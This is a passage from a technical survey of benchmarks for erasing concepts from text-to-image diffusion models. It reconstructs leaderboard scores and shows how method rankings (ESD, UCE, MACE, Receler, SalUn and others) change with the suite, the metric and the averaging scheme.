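The leaderboard doesn't define $S$ and $Q$, but the published numbers are enough to reconstruct them. In each column, the best method seems to get 1, the worst gets 0, and the others fall in between:

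$$n(x) = \frac{x - x_{\text{worst}}}{x_{\text{best}} - x_{\text{worst}}}$$

$S$ is the mean of four such values, for the three attacks and UA, and $Q$ is the mean of the values for FID, CLIP score, TIFA and IRA. This calculation reproduces all 24 published BenchScores to within about 0.0001, provided the UA-IRA column is the mean of UA and IRA and both are multiples of 10%.

Under this system, a method's score depends on which other methods are on the leaderboard. CA gets zero for its 20% on I2P because no other method did worse, and SAFREE gets full marks for a TIFA of only 40%. ESD, TraSCE and Concept Steerers produce poor images, which widens the range of the quality scales. If these three were removed, SSD would fall from first to third, behind MACE and UCE.

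The reconstruction also points to a probable mistake in $S$, which goes up when UA goes down. Eval-Learn defines UA as UnlearnCanvas does, so higher should be better. The inferred UA values fit this definition, since CA, CoGFD and SAFREE, which have the highest I2P rates, all have a UA of 10% or less. If $S$ does count UA backwards, correcting it would put SLD first, just ahead of MACE, with SSD third.

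### UnlearnCanvas's leaderboard and the 2025 challenge

The UnlearnCanvas leaderboard reports the suite's scores separately and has no overall score. Researchers can send in unlearned models for Zhang and colleagues to evaluate, which prevents entrants from choosing favourable test settings. The board lists only five of the original nine methods (ESD, FMN, UCE, CA and SalUn), with their 2024 scores. It omits SAEParate, HGSS and the other methods that have since overtaken SalUn. One of its tables also wrongly gives ESD's six accuracies and FMN's FID as SalUn's.

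The Generative Machine Unlearning Challenge of 2025 (Genμ) was a competition. Entrants had to remove concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and could submit 20 models with one concept removed from each, one model with all the concepts removed together, or one with them removed in sequence. Thakral, Pathak and colleagues (2025), in *Genm*, call its main measure the Erasing-Retention-Robustness score, or ERR. It is the harmonic mean of five accuracies:

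$$\text{ERR} = \frac{5}{\dfrac{1}{A_{\text{fgt}}} + \dfrac{1}{A_{\text{ret}}} + \dfrac{1}{A_{\text{adj}}} + \dfrac{1}{A_{\text{ind}}} + \dfrac{1}{A_{\text{adv}}}}$$

$A_{\text{fgt}}$, $A_{\text{ind}}$ and $A_{\text{adv}}$ measure removal with direct, indirect and adversarial prompts, respectively. $A_{\text{ret}}$ measures the retention of unrelated concepts, and $A_{\text{adj}}$ measures the retention of closely related ones. Higher is better for all five.

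Suppose a model scores 95, 90, 80 and 75 on four measures and 20 on resistance to adversarial prompts. Its plain average is 72, but the low score pulls its ERR down to 51. Unlike the UnlearnCanvas average, ERR is close to zero for a model that has unlearned nothing.

The eval-unlearn library also has a metric called ERR, but its version includes only forgetting, retention and adversarial robustness. With scores of 95, 90 and 20 on these parts, the same model would get an ERR of 42. The two versions aren't comparable, even though Mansi and colleagues cite the challenge as their source.

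Genμ Challenge's *About the Challenge* describes two stages of judging. Entrants first ran an evaluation script and uploaded the results, which covered only removal. A committee then tested the submitted models for both removal and retention. After technical problems with the online leaderboard, the organisers decided to judge entries only on the submitted models. Ties go to the model whose weights changed less, although a small change in weights can still greatly change the images.

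### What method papers used in 2026

A suite can settle which method is best only if researchers use it. The table below covers four methods from 2026 and two older ones. MiM-MU comes from Cheng and colleagues, OCE from *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* and CARE from Upman and colleagues. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduced CEASE, which is designed for successive removals. Of the older methods, SPEED is a closed-form edit and AdaVD acts while the model runs.

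| Method | Source of the tests | Concepts removed | Main scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiM-MU | UnlearnCanvas, plus COCO captions | 50 styles, 20 objects | UA, IRA, CRA, FID |
| OCE | Partly the SPEED paper | 10 everyday classes, 3 painters, up to 100 celebrities, nudity | Recognition rates, CLIP score, FID, attack success rates |
| CARE | AdaVD paper | 3 cartoon characters, 3 painters, 3 celebrities | CLIP score, FID |
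| CEASE | MACE and SPEED papers | 100 each of celebrities, styles, and objects or characters | Recognition rates, CLIP score, FID, LPIPS (visual difference) |

Of the four papers in the table, only MiM-MU uses one of the main suites. Four papers are too few to estimate how often new work uses them, and SAEParate and HGSS also used UnlearnCanvas in 2026. But the table shows that researchers still build their comparisons on earlier method papers. This is convenient, partly because they can reuse published scores. Upman and colleagues, for example, copied the scores of CARE's competitors from the AdaVD tests and ran only CARE themselves, so small differences in set-up could look like differences between methods.

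OCE and CEASE each have the best overall results in their own papers, but we can't tell from these results which is better. Both papers test the removal of 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4, using prompts and scores partly taken from SPEED. OCE removes all 100 together, while CEASE removes them one after another. The table shows the percentage of pictures in which a detector recognised the celebrity.

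| Method | Removed, together | Retained, together | Removed, in sequence | Retained, in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 99 | 98 | 88 | 71 |
| UCE | 59 | 77 | 0 | 0 |
| SPEED | 5 | 93 | 0 | 54 |
| ESD | 19 | 24 | 23 | 13 |
| OCE | 3 | 94 | – | – |
| CEASE | – | – | 4 | 66 |

UCE removes too little in one test and destroys every face in the other. Anyone claiming that a method is the best at removing 100 celebrities therefore needs to specify how the removal requests arrive. The base models' scores on retained celebrities also differ by 27 points, so the tests must differ in other ways. CEASE's 66% is 93% of its base model's rate, which is closer to OCE's 97% than the raw scores suggest.

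The choice of score also affects how methods compare. In the OCE paper's test on everyday classes, MACE keeps 97% of the other classes recognisable and ranks second overall. In the CARE paper, after the removal of Snoopy, MACE has the worst FID of seven methods on four of the five retained concepts. The two tests use different concepts and different measures. A recognition rate ignores changes that leave the object identifiable, whereas FID also penalises harmless changes. AdaVD and CARE are designed to act only on words close to the target, so a test based on FID suits them.

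Even there, CARE doesn't lead on every measure. When it removes Snoopy and Mickey Mouse together, its CLIP score for Mickey is 22.6, compared with 19.9 for AdaVD (lower means better removal).

Vision Unlearning, a second library, might make it easier to use a suite without rebuilding its code. It offers a common interface for methods and metrics, and includes its own benchmark, I-CARE, and a module for UnlearnCanvas.

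### Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux

Most of the main suites' published results are for Stable Diffusion 1.4 or 1.5. Six-CD includes a small test on Stable Diffusion 3, and HUB's follow-up tried CASE on SDXL and Flux. Two narrower suites from 2026 use newer models.

*LU-500* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests the removal of company logos from Stable Diffusion 3 medium. It draws its companies from the Fortune Global 500 and keeps 9,584 prompts that produced the right logo. About half are direct requests for the logo, and the rest describe a setting where it would naturally appear, such as a shop or an advertisement. A logo fills a small part of the picture, so the ideal method would remove it and leave the rest unchanged.

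The table gives results for the direct prompts. The first score compares the detected logo with the company's name, and the second compares the whole picture before and after unlearning. ProLU is Li and colleagues' own baseline, in which language models rewrite the prompt to avoid the logo.

| Method | Logo CLIP score (lower is better) | Picture SSIM (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.32 | 1 |
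| SEGA, weakest setting | 0.32 | 0.97 |
| SEGA, strongest setting | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| SLD, weakest setting | 0.32 | 0.86 |
| SLD, strongest setting | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Negative prompt | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| ProLU | 0.26 | 0.55 |

Stronger settings change the picture a lot but the logo only a little. Li and colleagues score a picture as zero if the detector finds no logo, so ProLU's average of 0.26 suggests that the detector still found one in most of its pictures, or about 80% of them if those logos scored 0.32 as before. All the methods in this table act on the prompt or during generation. Li and colleagues ran ESD and FMN only on older models.

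The other suite, CoME-Bench, comes from *Mosaic* and uses Flux.1-dev. Each of its 28,000 prompts combines two or three targets in one scene, such as Mario and a polar bear, which older models often fail to draw together. The targets are HUB's ten characters and ten objects. A prompt is included only if Flux draws every target with three different random seeds.

With two characters in the scene, the erasure success rate was 55% for Mosaic, 29% for MACE and 4% for EraseAnything, a method designed for Flux. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, MACE left HUB's characters in only 5% of pictures. Removing two characters at once is harder, but part of the gap between MACE's results may come from adapting it to a model it wasn't designed for.

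Older erasure methods are generally hard to adapt to newer models. Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux use a transformer instead of a U-Net and have no separate cross-attention layers for UCE and ESD-x to edit. *GEM* (2026) includes versions of ESD, CA and UCE for the newer models but leaves out Receler and STEREO because their code doesn't work with them. It found only two existing erasure methods for Flux, and notes that the right settings for ESD on these models are less established. A poor score for an adapted method could therefore reflect the adaptation rather than the method itself.

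Scores with the same name also aren't always comparable. *Differential Vector Erasure* (2026) reports UA and IRA on Flux.1-dev, but it uses its own tests and different classifiers from UnlearnCanvas, so its scores don't belong in the same table as SalUn's or SAEParate's.

Hardware is another obstacle. *A Unified Framework for Diffusion Model Unlearning with f-Divergence* (2025) removes nudity and Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion 3 and a Flux model, but its researchers lacked the GPU capacity to try Qwen-Image. Mansi and colleagues list SDXL as future work for eval-unlearn, though Free Run can already score an SDXL model unlearned with other software.

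## How method rankings change between suites

Researchers have tested several older methods on most of the suites, so the rankings can be compared. They agree fairly well on which methods remove a painter's style, but much less on which methods preserve everything else. Some of the disagreement comes from the settings, and some only from how each suite averages its scores.

### One order for removal, several for retention

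ESD, UCE and CA are the only methods that UnlearnCanvas, HUB and EMMA all tested. The table shows their style results from these three suites and EraseBench, along with results for MACE and Receler. The first four rows give the percentage of pictures in which a detector still finds the removed style, so lower is better. The last four rows give retention as a percentage, so higher is better.

| Test | Base model | ESD | UCE | CA | MACE | Receler |
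|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnlearnCanvas, target left | 98 | 1 | 2 | 39 | – | – |
| HUB, target left | 64 | 10 | 36 | 41 | 20 | 4 |
| EMMA, target left | 68 | 2 | 5 | 14 | 4 | – |
| EraseBench, target left | 72 | 15 | 21 | – | 20 | 9 |
| UnlearnCanvas, other styles kept | 98 | 81 | 60 | 96 | – | – |
| HUB, neighbours kept | 70 | 38 | 70 | 68 | 47 | 34 |
| EMMA, similar styles kept | 69 | 20 | 30 | 28 | 58 | – |
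| EraseBench, similar styles kept | 69 | 40 | 61 | – | 49 | 23 |

For removal, ESD ranks first, UCE second and CA third in all three suites. With only three methods, the suites would agree by chance once in 36 times if every order were equally likely. ESD and UCE are practically tied in UnlearnCanvas, because ESD leads by only 0.2 points and Zhang and colleagues say only that the variance of their results is below 1%. If UnlearnCanvas only has to agree with the other two suites on last place, the chance rises to one in 18.

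The rankings of the other methods are further evidence that the suites agree. HUB and EMMA both rank four methods in the order ESD, MACE, UCE, CA. HUB and EraseBench both rank Receler first, then ESD, MACE and UCE, although MACE and UCE are too close to separate in EraseBench.

UCE's results differ greatly between suites despite the shared order. Relative to the base model, UCE removes 98% of the target style in UnlearnCanvas and 93% in EMMA, but only 43% in HUB. HUB's varied prompts often describe a painter's typical subjects as well as naming the painter, which probably explains part of the gap.

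For retention, UnlearnCanvas ranks CA first, then ESD and UCE, while HUB and EMMA both rank UCE first, then CA and ESD. The agreement between HUB and EMMA is weak evidence, since at least two of the three suites would agree 44% of the time if the orders were random, and UCE leads CA by only 2 or 3 points in both HUB and EMMA. ESD's last place in those two suites is a firmer result, because it scores well below the other two methods.

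MACE's rank depends on which neighbours a suite tests. It preserves similar styles best in EMMA but ranks third of the four shared methods in HUB. EMMA tests only other painters, whereas HUB tests concepts that CLIP places close to the erased one. In Moon and colleagues' examples, after MACE erased Van Gogh, the model drew a recognisable Manet in nine of ten pictures, Renoir in seven, Darwin in three and Woolf in none. These are only four hand-picked words with ten pictures each, but they suggest that MACE preserves painters better than it preserves other people whose names CLIP places close to the erased one.

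### Why UCE has an FID of 182 in one suite and 13.8 in another

UCE has the worst FID of nine methods in UnlearnCanvas (182) and the best of seven in HUB's overall results (13.8). The papers' appendices allow at least a partial check of five possible explanations.

HUB's FID uses COCO captions, so it can miss even severe damage to painters' styles. Zhang and colleagues describe their FID only as a measure of generation quality and don't name the reference pictures. However, their FID ranks the nine methods in much the same order as the average of the suite's four retention scores (rank correlation 0.90, with both ordered from best to worst). UCE's FID of 182 therefore seems to reflect the same damage as its low retention scores.

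EMMA uses a third version of FID, which compares real COCO photographs with images generated from the suite's own removal and retention prompts. For styles, this means that models that no longer produce paintings score better. The base model scores 111, UCE 99 and ESD 86 (lower is better), even though ESD preserves fewer painters' styles than the other two. Of the four methods based on Stable Diffusion 1.4, UCE has the best FID for objects and the worst for styles.

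The choice of pictures can explain why the FIDs differ so much, but it can't explain why UnlearnCanvas also finds low retention for UCE.

Evaluations differ in the concept they substitute for the erased one. UnlearnCanvas chose replacements alphabetically, so "dogs" became "fishes", for example. EMMA used "art style" for painters and a broader category for objects. Amara and colleagues used an empty prompt, and Moon and colleagues followed the original implementation.

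For styles, the replacement doesn't seem to be the main cause. UCE keeps 61% of the base model's performance on other styles in UnlearnCanvas and 59% on randomly chosen painters in EMMA, even though EMMA's replacement is more sensible. HUB's figure of almost 100% is arguably the unusual one. In HUB's follow-up, UCE keeps only 22% of the base model's performance on other painters, although that figure may be wrong.

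The results for objects are different. The table shows the percentage of the base model's performance on other objects that remains after unlearning. The UnlearnCanvas percentages are based on an assumed base model score of 98%.

| Suite | Objects tested | ESD | UCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnlearnCanvas | The other 19 | 57 | 40 |
| EMMA | 15 at random | 93 | 99 |
| EraseBench | Similar ones | 78 | 97 |
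| SEE | All remaining ones | 58 | 73 |

UnlearnCanvas is the only suite in which UCE preserves fewer objects than ESD. A poor replacement may contribute, but ESD uses no replacement and also loses far more objects in UnlearnCanvas than in EMMA, so something else about UnlearnCanvas must make object retention harder. In EMMA, MACE replaced every object with "sky" and still kept 97% of the base model's performance on random objects, which also suggests that the replacement is not the whole explanation.

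UnlearnCanvas fine-tunes its base model on its own images, while the other suites use unmodified models. Fine-tuning could make the model depend more on a few weights that UCE and ESD then change, which would be consistent with both methods doing worse on this suite. Nobody has published a test of this that runs the same UCE edit with the same prompts on both the original and fine-tuned models.

**Protected concepts.** Zhang and colleagues mention no list of concepts for UCE to preserve. Amara and colleagues kept each method's default list, and Moon and colleagues write only that they used the original training settings. The running times suggest that the set-ups differed. On A6000 graphics cards, UCE took 434 seconds in UnlearnCanvas and about 6 seconds in HUB. In EMMA, it took 667 seconds for a style and 47 for an object. A longer list of concepts takes longer to process, but other steps,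 such as loading the model, also add to the running time.

**Shared wording.** UCE's formula suggests one more explanation. Suppose the researchers erase one embedding $c$, protect nothing, and add a term of strength $\lambda$ that keeps the new matrix $W$ close to the old one. Without protected concepts, the calculation needs some term of this kind, because the matrix that UCE has to invert would otherwise have no inverse. The new matrix then minimises

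$$\|Wc - v^*\|^2 + \lambda\|W - W^{\text{old}}\|^2$$

and the output for any other embedding $d$ changes by

$$Wd - W^{\text{old}}d = \frac{c \cdot d}{\lambda + \|c\|^2}\,\big(v^* - W^{\text{old}}c\big)$$

The damage to $d$ grows with $c \cdot d$, its similarity to the erased text, and with the distance between the replacement's output and the old one. Zhang and colleagues used whole phrases such as "An image in Vibrant Flow style" as replacements, and almost the same words appear in every test prompt. If they also used a whole phrase for the erased style, the edit would affect every prompt in the suite, including prompts for objects in other styles. COCO captions and HUB's prompts for neighbours, which have the form "a photo of manet", share much less of this wording.

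This would fit UCE's heavy losses across UnlearnCanvas and its good scores in HUB, but it is a conjecture. An easy test would be to reword the retention prompts for a single UCE model.

UCE's FID is also close to the base model's in another test with COCO captions, so the different pictures probably account for much of the gap between 13.8 and 182. How much each of the other four explanations contributes is unknown.

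### Different averages, different winners

HUB ranks its seven methods from 1 (best) to 7 in each of nine columns and averages the ranks. UCE comes first with 2.8. Three of the columns measure removal: target proportion, prompts in other languages, and attacks. Five measure retention or quality, and one measures efficiency. The table shows the average ranks for different choices of these columns. The table's last column gives the removal group and the retention and quality group equal weight and leaves out efficiency.

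| Method | All nine | Removal | Retention and quality | Half and half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 2.8 | 5.7 | 1.2 | 3.4 |
| Receler | 3.3 | 1.0 | 4.6 | 2.8 |
| SLD | 3.7 | 4.7 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| CA | 3.7 | 7.0 | 1.8 | 4.4 |
| ESD | 4.0 | 2.3 | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| MACE | 4.9 | 3.7 | 5.4 | 4.5 |
| SA | 5.7 | 3.7 | 6.6 | 5.1 |

On removal alone, UCE is sixth of seven and Receler is first in every column. UCE leads overall because HUB has more columns for retention and quality than for removal. With efficiency left out and a weight $w$ on removal, the two methods are level when

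$$5.67w + 1.2(1-w) = 1.0w + 4.6(1-w)$$

which gives $w \approx 0.42$. Receler wins if removal counts for more than 42% of the total, and UCE wins if it counts for less. HUB's columns give removal a weight of 33%, or 38% without efficiency.

HUB's results give no reason to prefer 38% to 50%. A company that must keep a character out of its pictures would probably want a higher weight on removal, while someone making a general-purpose model might prefer a lower one.

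UCE's sixth place for removal is an average of very different results. For celebrities, UCE is first or tied for first in all three removal columns, and for characters it is second in all three. For styles, it is sixth in all three, and for NSFW content it is last in two and sixth in the other. Its removal rank is therefore misleading for someone who wants to remove a celebrity, as is its overall rank of first for someone who wants to remove nudity.

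Ranks also don't show the size of each difference. Receler, ESD and MACE rank consecutively on aesthetic score, with 5.270, 5.265 and 5.262. SA and SLD also rank consecutively on FID, although SA's 32.6 is almost twice SLD's 16.6.

HUB even seems to contradict itself on image quality. One of its tables gives MACE the best average FID of the seven methods, while its table of ranks puts MACE fifth. Recalculating both from the category scores shows that neither is wrong. MACE's FID is about 13.0 for celebrities, 13.1 for styles and 13.0 for characters, but 22.2 for its single NSFW model. If each of the 31 models counts equally, the average is

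$$\frac{10(12.975 + 13.094 + 12.988) + 22.153}{31} = 13.3$$

and if each of the four categories counts equally, it is

$$\frac{12.975 + 13.094 + 12.988 + 22.153}{4} = 15.3$$

The NSFW model makes up 3% of the average when models count equally and 25% when categories do. UCE's FID is 13.8 either way, but it ranks first of the seven methods when categories count equally and third, behind MACE and CA, when models do. All the other ranks in HUB's table match its published scores.

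Rankings on EraseBench also depend on which scores are combined. For artists, the harmonic mean of removal and retention puts UCE first with 68.8 and MACE second with 60.9. The published version of the suite adds generality, the score for paraphrases, and MACE then leads with 61.7 to UCE's 60.0. For subsets and supersets, the same addition moves UCE from fourth of five to last.

### The same methods on nudity, counting and colour

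In *Erasure or Erosion?*, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) removed nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and then tested whether the model could still combine things correctly in harmless pictures. One prompt is for a green banana and a brown dog, and a damaged model may leave out the dog or put the colours on the wrong objects. The main suites mostly don't measure this kind of damage.

The study ran 16 methods, one of them in two versions, through T2I-CompBench++, an existing test whose eight categories include colour, spatial relations and counting. It also ran 12 methods through GenEval, which checks the number, position and colour of objects in a picture. To measure nudity removal, it used the 200 I2P prompts that most reliably produced nudity. The base model scored 0% for removal on these prompts, so they avoid I2P's usual problem of producing mostly harmless pictures.

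The table shows 11 of the methods. The colour, position and counting scores come from T2I-CompBench++, where "position" means relations such as left and right. Higher scores are better, except for FID.

| Method | Nudity removed (%) | Colour | Position | Counting | T2I-CompBench++ mean | GenEval mean | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0 | 0.357 | 0.117 | 0.449 | 0.321 | 0.459 | 17.9 |
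| UCE | 93.5 | 0.351 | 0.092 | 0.430 | 0.324 | 0.440 | 18.2 |
| SPM | 59.0 | 0.345 | 0.125 | 0.448 | 0.322 | 0.463 | 18.0 |
| ACE | 99.5 | 0.351 | 0.080 | 0.455 | 0.321 | 0.466 | 18.3 |
| FMN | 32.0 | 0.302 | 0.113 | 0.441 | 0.310 | 0.434 | 17.7 |
| Receler | 95.0 | 0.289 | 0.090 | 0.433 | 0.299 | 0.439 | 18.2 |
| ESD | 93.0 | 0.260 | 0.086 | 0.405 | 0.287 | 0.408 | 18.0 |
| MACE | 89.5 | 0.263 | 0.056 | 0.358 | 0.267 | 0.386 | 18.8 |
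| AdvUnlearn | 100 | 0.171 | 0.052 | 0.225 | 0.203 | 0.412 | 18.5 |
| SalUn | 100 | 0.121 | 0.028 | 0.220 | 0.166 | 0.137 | 23.0 |
| SHS | 100 | 0.104 | 0.002 | 0.086 | 0.118 | 0.016 | 49.5 |
| EDiff | 100 | 0.010 | 0.000 | 0.043 | 0.052 | 0.016 | 73.1 |

Position scores fall most, by an average of 41% across all the unlearned models, followed by colour at 29% and counting at 23%. FID misses much of this damage. AdvUnlearn's FID is only 0.6 above the base model's, but its colour score falls by half. On the I2P prompts rewritten without nudity, its score for matching the text falls by 64%.

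The results from Komaei Koma and colleagues only weakly support the consistent trade-off they describe between removing nudity and preserving composition. The methods whose composition scores collapse all remove 100% of the nudity, but ACE removes 99.5% with no loss on average, and FMN removes only 32% and still loses a little. Across all 17 models, the rank correlation between removal and the T2I-CompBench++ mean is −0.33, which could easily be chance.

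Small differences in the table are also unreliable. In the test's shape category, 11 of the 17 unlearned models score higher than the base model, some by more than 10%. Removing nudity is unlikely to make a model better at generating shapes, so changes of this size may be noise or a flaw in the measure. UCE's 38% drop on GenEval's own position score corresponds to a fall from 13 correct pictures in 400 to 8.

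The collapse of SalUn, SHS and EDiff is far too large to be noise. It also contradicts UnlearnCanvas, where SalUn had the best retention and UCE the worst. Seven methods appear in both studies:

| Method | UnlearnCanvas, average retention (%) | Rank | T2I-CompBench++ mean | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SalUn | 95.4 | 1 | 0.166 | 5 |
| SPM | 87.3 | 2 | 0.322 | 2 |
| EDiff | 78.8 | 3 | 0.052 | 7 |
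| ESD | 68.7 | 4 | 0.287 | 4 |
| SHS | 68.2 | 5 | 0.118 | 6 |
| FMN | 66.9 | 6 | 0.310 | 3 |
| UCE | 45.5 | 7 | 0.324 | 1 |

The rank correlation between the two columns is −0.39. For FID, the correlation between the studies is −0.04. With only seven methods, neither is clearly different from zero, but a method chosen for its retention in UnlearnCanvas would do badly here.

The studies differ in their targets, base models and settings, so the cause of the change in ranking is uncertain. SalUn's training images and its tuning for UnlearnCanvas may have helped it there. Nudity may also be harder for SalUn to remove because the concept has no single obvious replacement.

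Rankings agree much better when researchers run two tests on the same unlearned models. For the 12 methods scored on both T2I-CompBench++ and GenEval, the rank correlation between the mean scores is about 0.94. Ren and colleagues found correlations of at least 0.977 between results on Six-CD's full prompt sets and on its smaller subsets. These high figures suggest that how a team applies a method matters as much as which test it uses, but the tests compared are very similar, so the figures don't show that all suites would agree if run on the same models.

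### Nudity removal has no fixed order

UCE removes 93.5% of the nudity in *Erasure or Erosion?* but only 7% of the NSFW content in HUB. The next table shows the percentage of the base model's unwanted content that each of four methods removed in five tests.

| Test | Detector | Receler | ESD | MACE | UCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HUB, all NSFW | Q16 | 58 | 47 | 47 | 7 |
| HUB follow-up, nudity | NudeNet | 60 | 60 | 84 | 48 |
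| Six-CD, nudity | NudeNet | – | 85 | 95 | 86 |
| EMMA, NSFW by name | Three detectors | – | 63 | 65 | 29 |
| *Erasure or Erosion?*, nudity | Not named | 95 | 93 | 90 | 94 |

MACE is first in three tests and last in one. UCE is last in three but roughly level with ESD in the other two.

The detector explains part of this, since UCE removed almost none of the nudity in HUB when Q16 was the detector. The targets also differ, because HUB's NSFW model has to unlearn three concepts at once, which may be harder for UCE than removing nudity alone. The last row can't reliably separate the four methods. Its rates are all multiples of 0.5%, so each method was probably tested on one image for each of the 200 prompts, which gives a standard error of about 2 points.

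The published version of EraseBench gives another ranking, based on testing three methods on a mixed group of NSFW, cultural and safety-related concepts. Receler has the best combined score for similar objects, but UCE has the best for both subsets and pairs.

### Orderings that are stable enough to use

Some method rankings hold in every suite that tested them, or in all but one. They apply to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 with one concept removed at a time.

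| Ordering | Suites that support it | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| ESD removes painters' styles more completely than MACE | HUB, EMMA, EraseBench, Six-CD | None |
| MACE preserves other painters better than ESD | EMMA, EraseBench, HUB's follow-up | None |
| Receler removes more of a style than ESD but preserves fewer neighbours | HUB, EraseBench | None |
| UCE removes a single celebrity almost completely | HUB, EMMA, Six-CD | None |
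| FMN removes objects and nudity poorly | UnlearnCanvas (objects), Six-CD, EMMA, *Erasure or Erosion?* (nudity) | None |
| CA removes objects less completely than ESD or UCE | UnlearnCanvas, EMMA | None |
| UCE preserves other objects better than ESD | EMMA, EraseBench, SEE | UnlearnCanvas |

Some rows are better supported than others. CA's weakness on objects is safe to rely on, because ESD and UCE lead it by more than 45 points in both suites. ESD's lead over MACE on styles is only 2 points in EMMA and 5 in EraseBench, so a different set of painters could reverse it. Most teams ran each method using its developers' public code, so a flaw in that code would affect several suites in the same way.

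The rankings for NSFW content are too unstable to use, except that FMN and SPM consistently do poorly. Results are also too unstable for UCE's preservation of other painters' styles, which ranges from 22% to 88% of the base model's performance, and for SalUn's retention in general. In these cases, a researcher would have to test the methods on the intended target with the intended settings.
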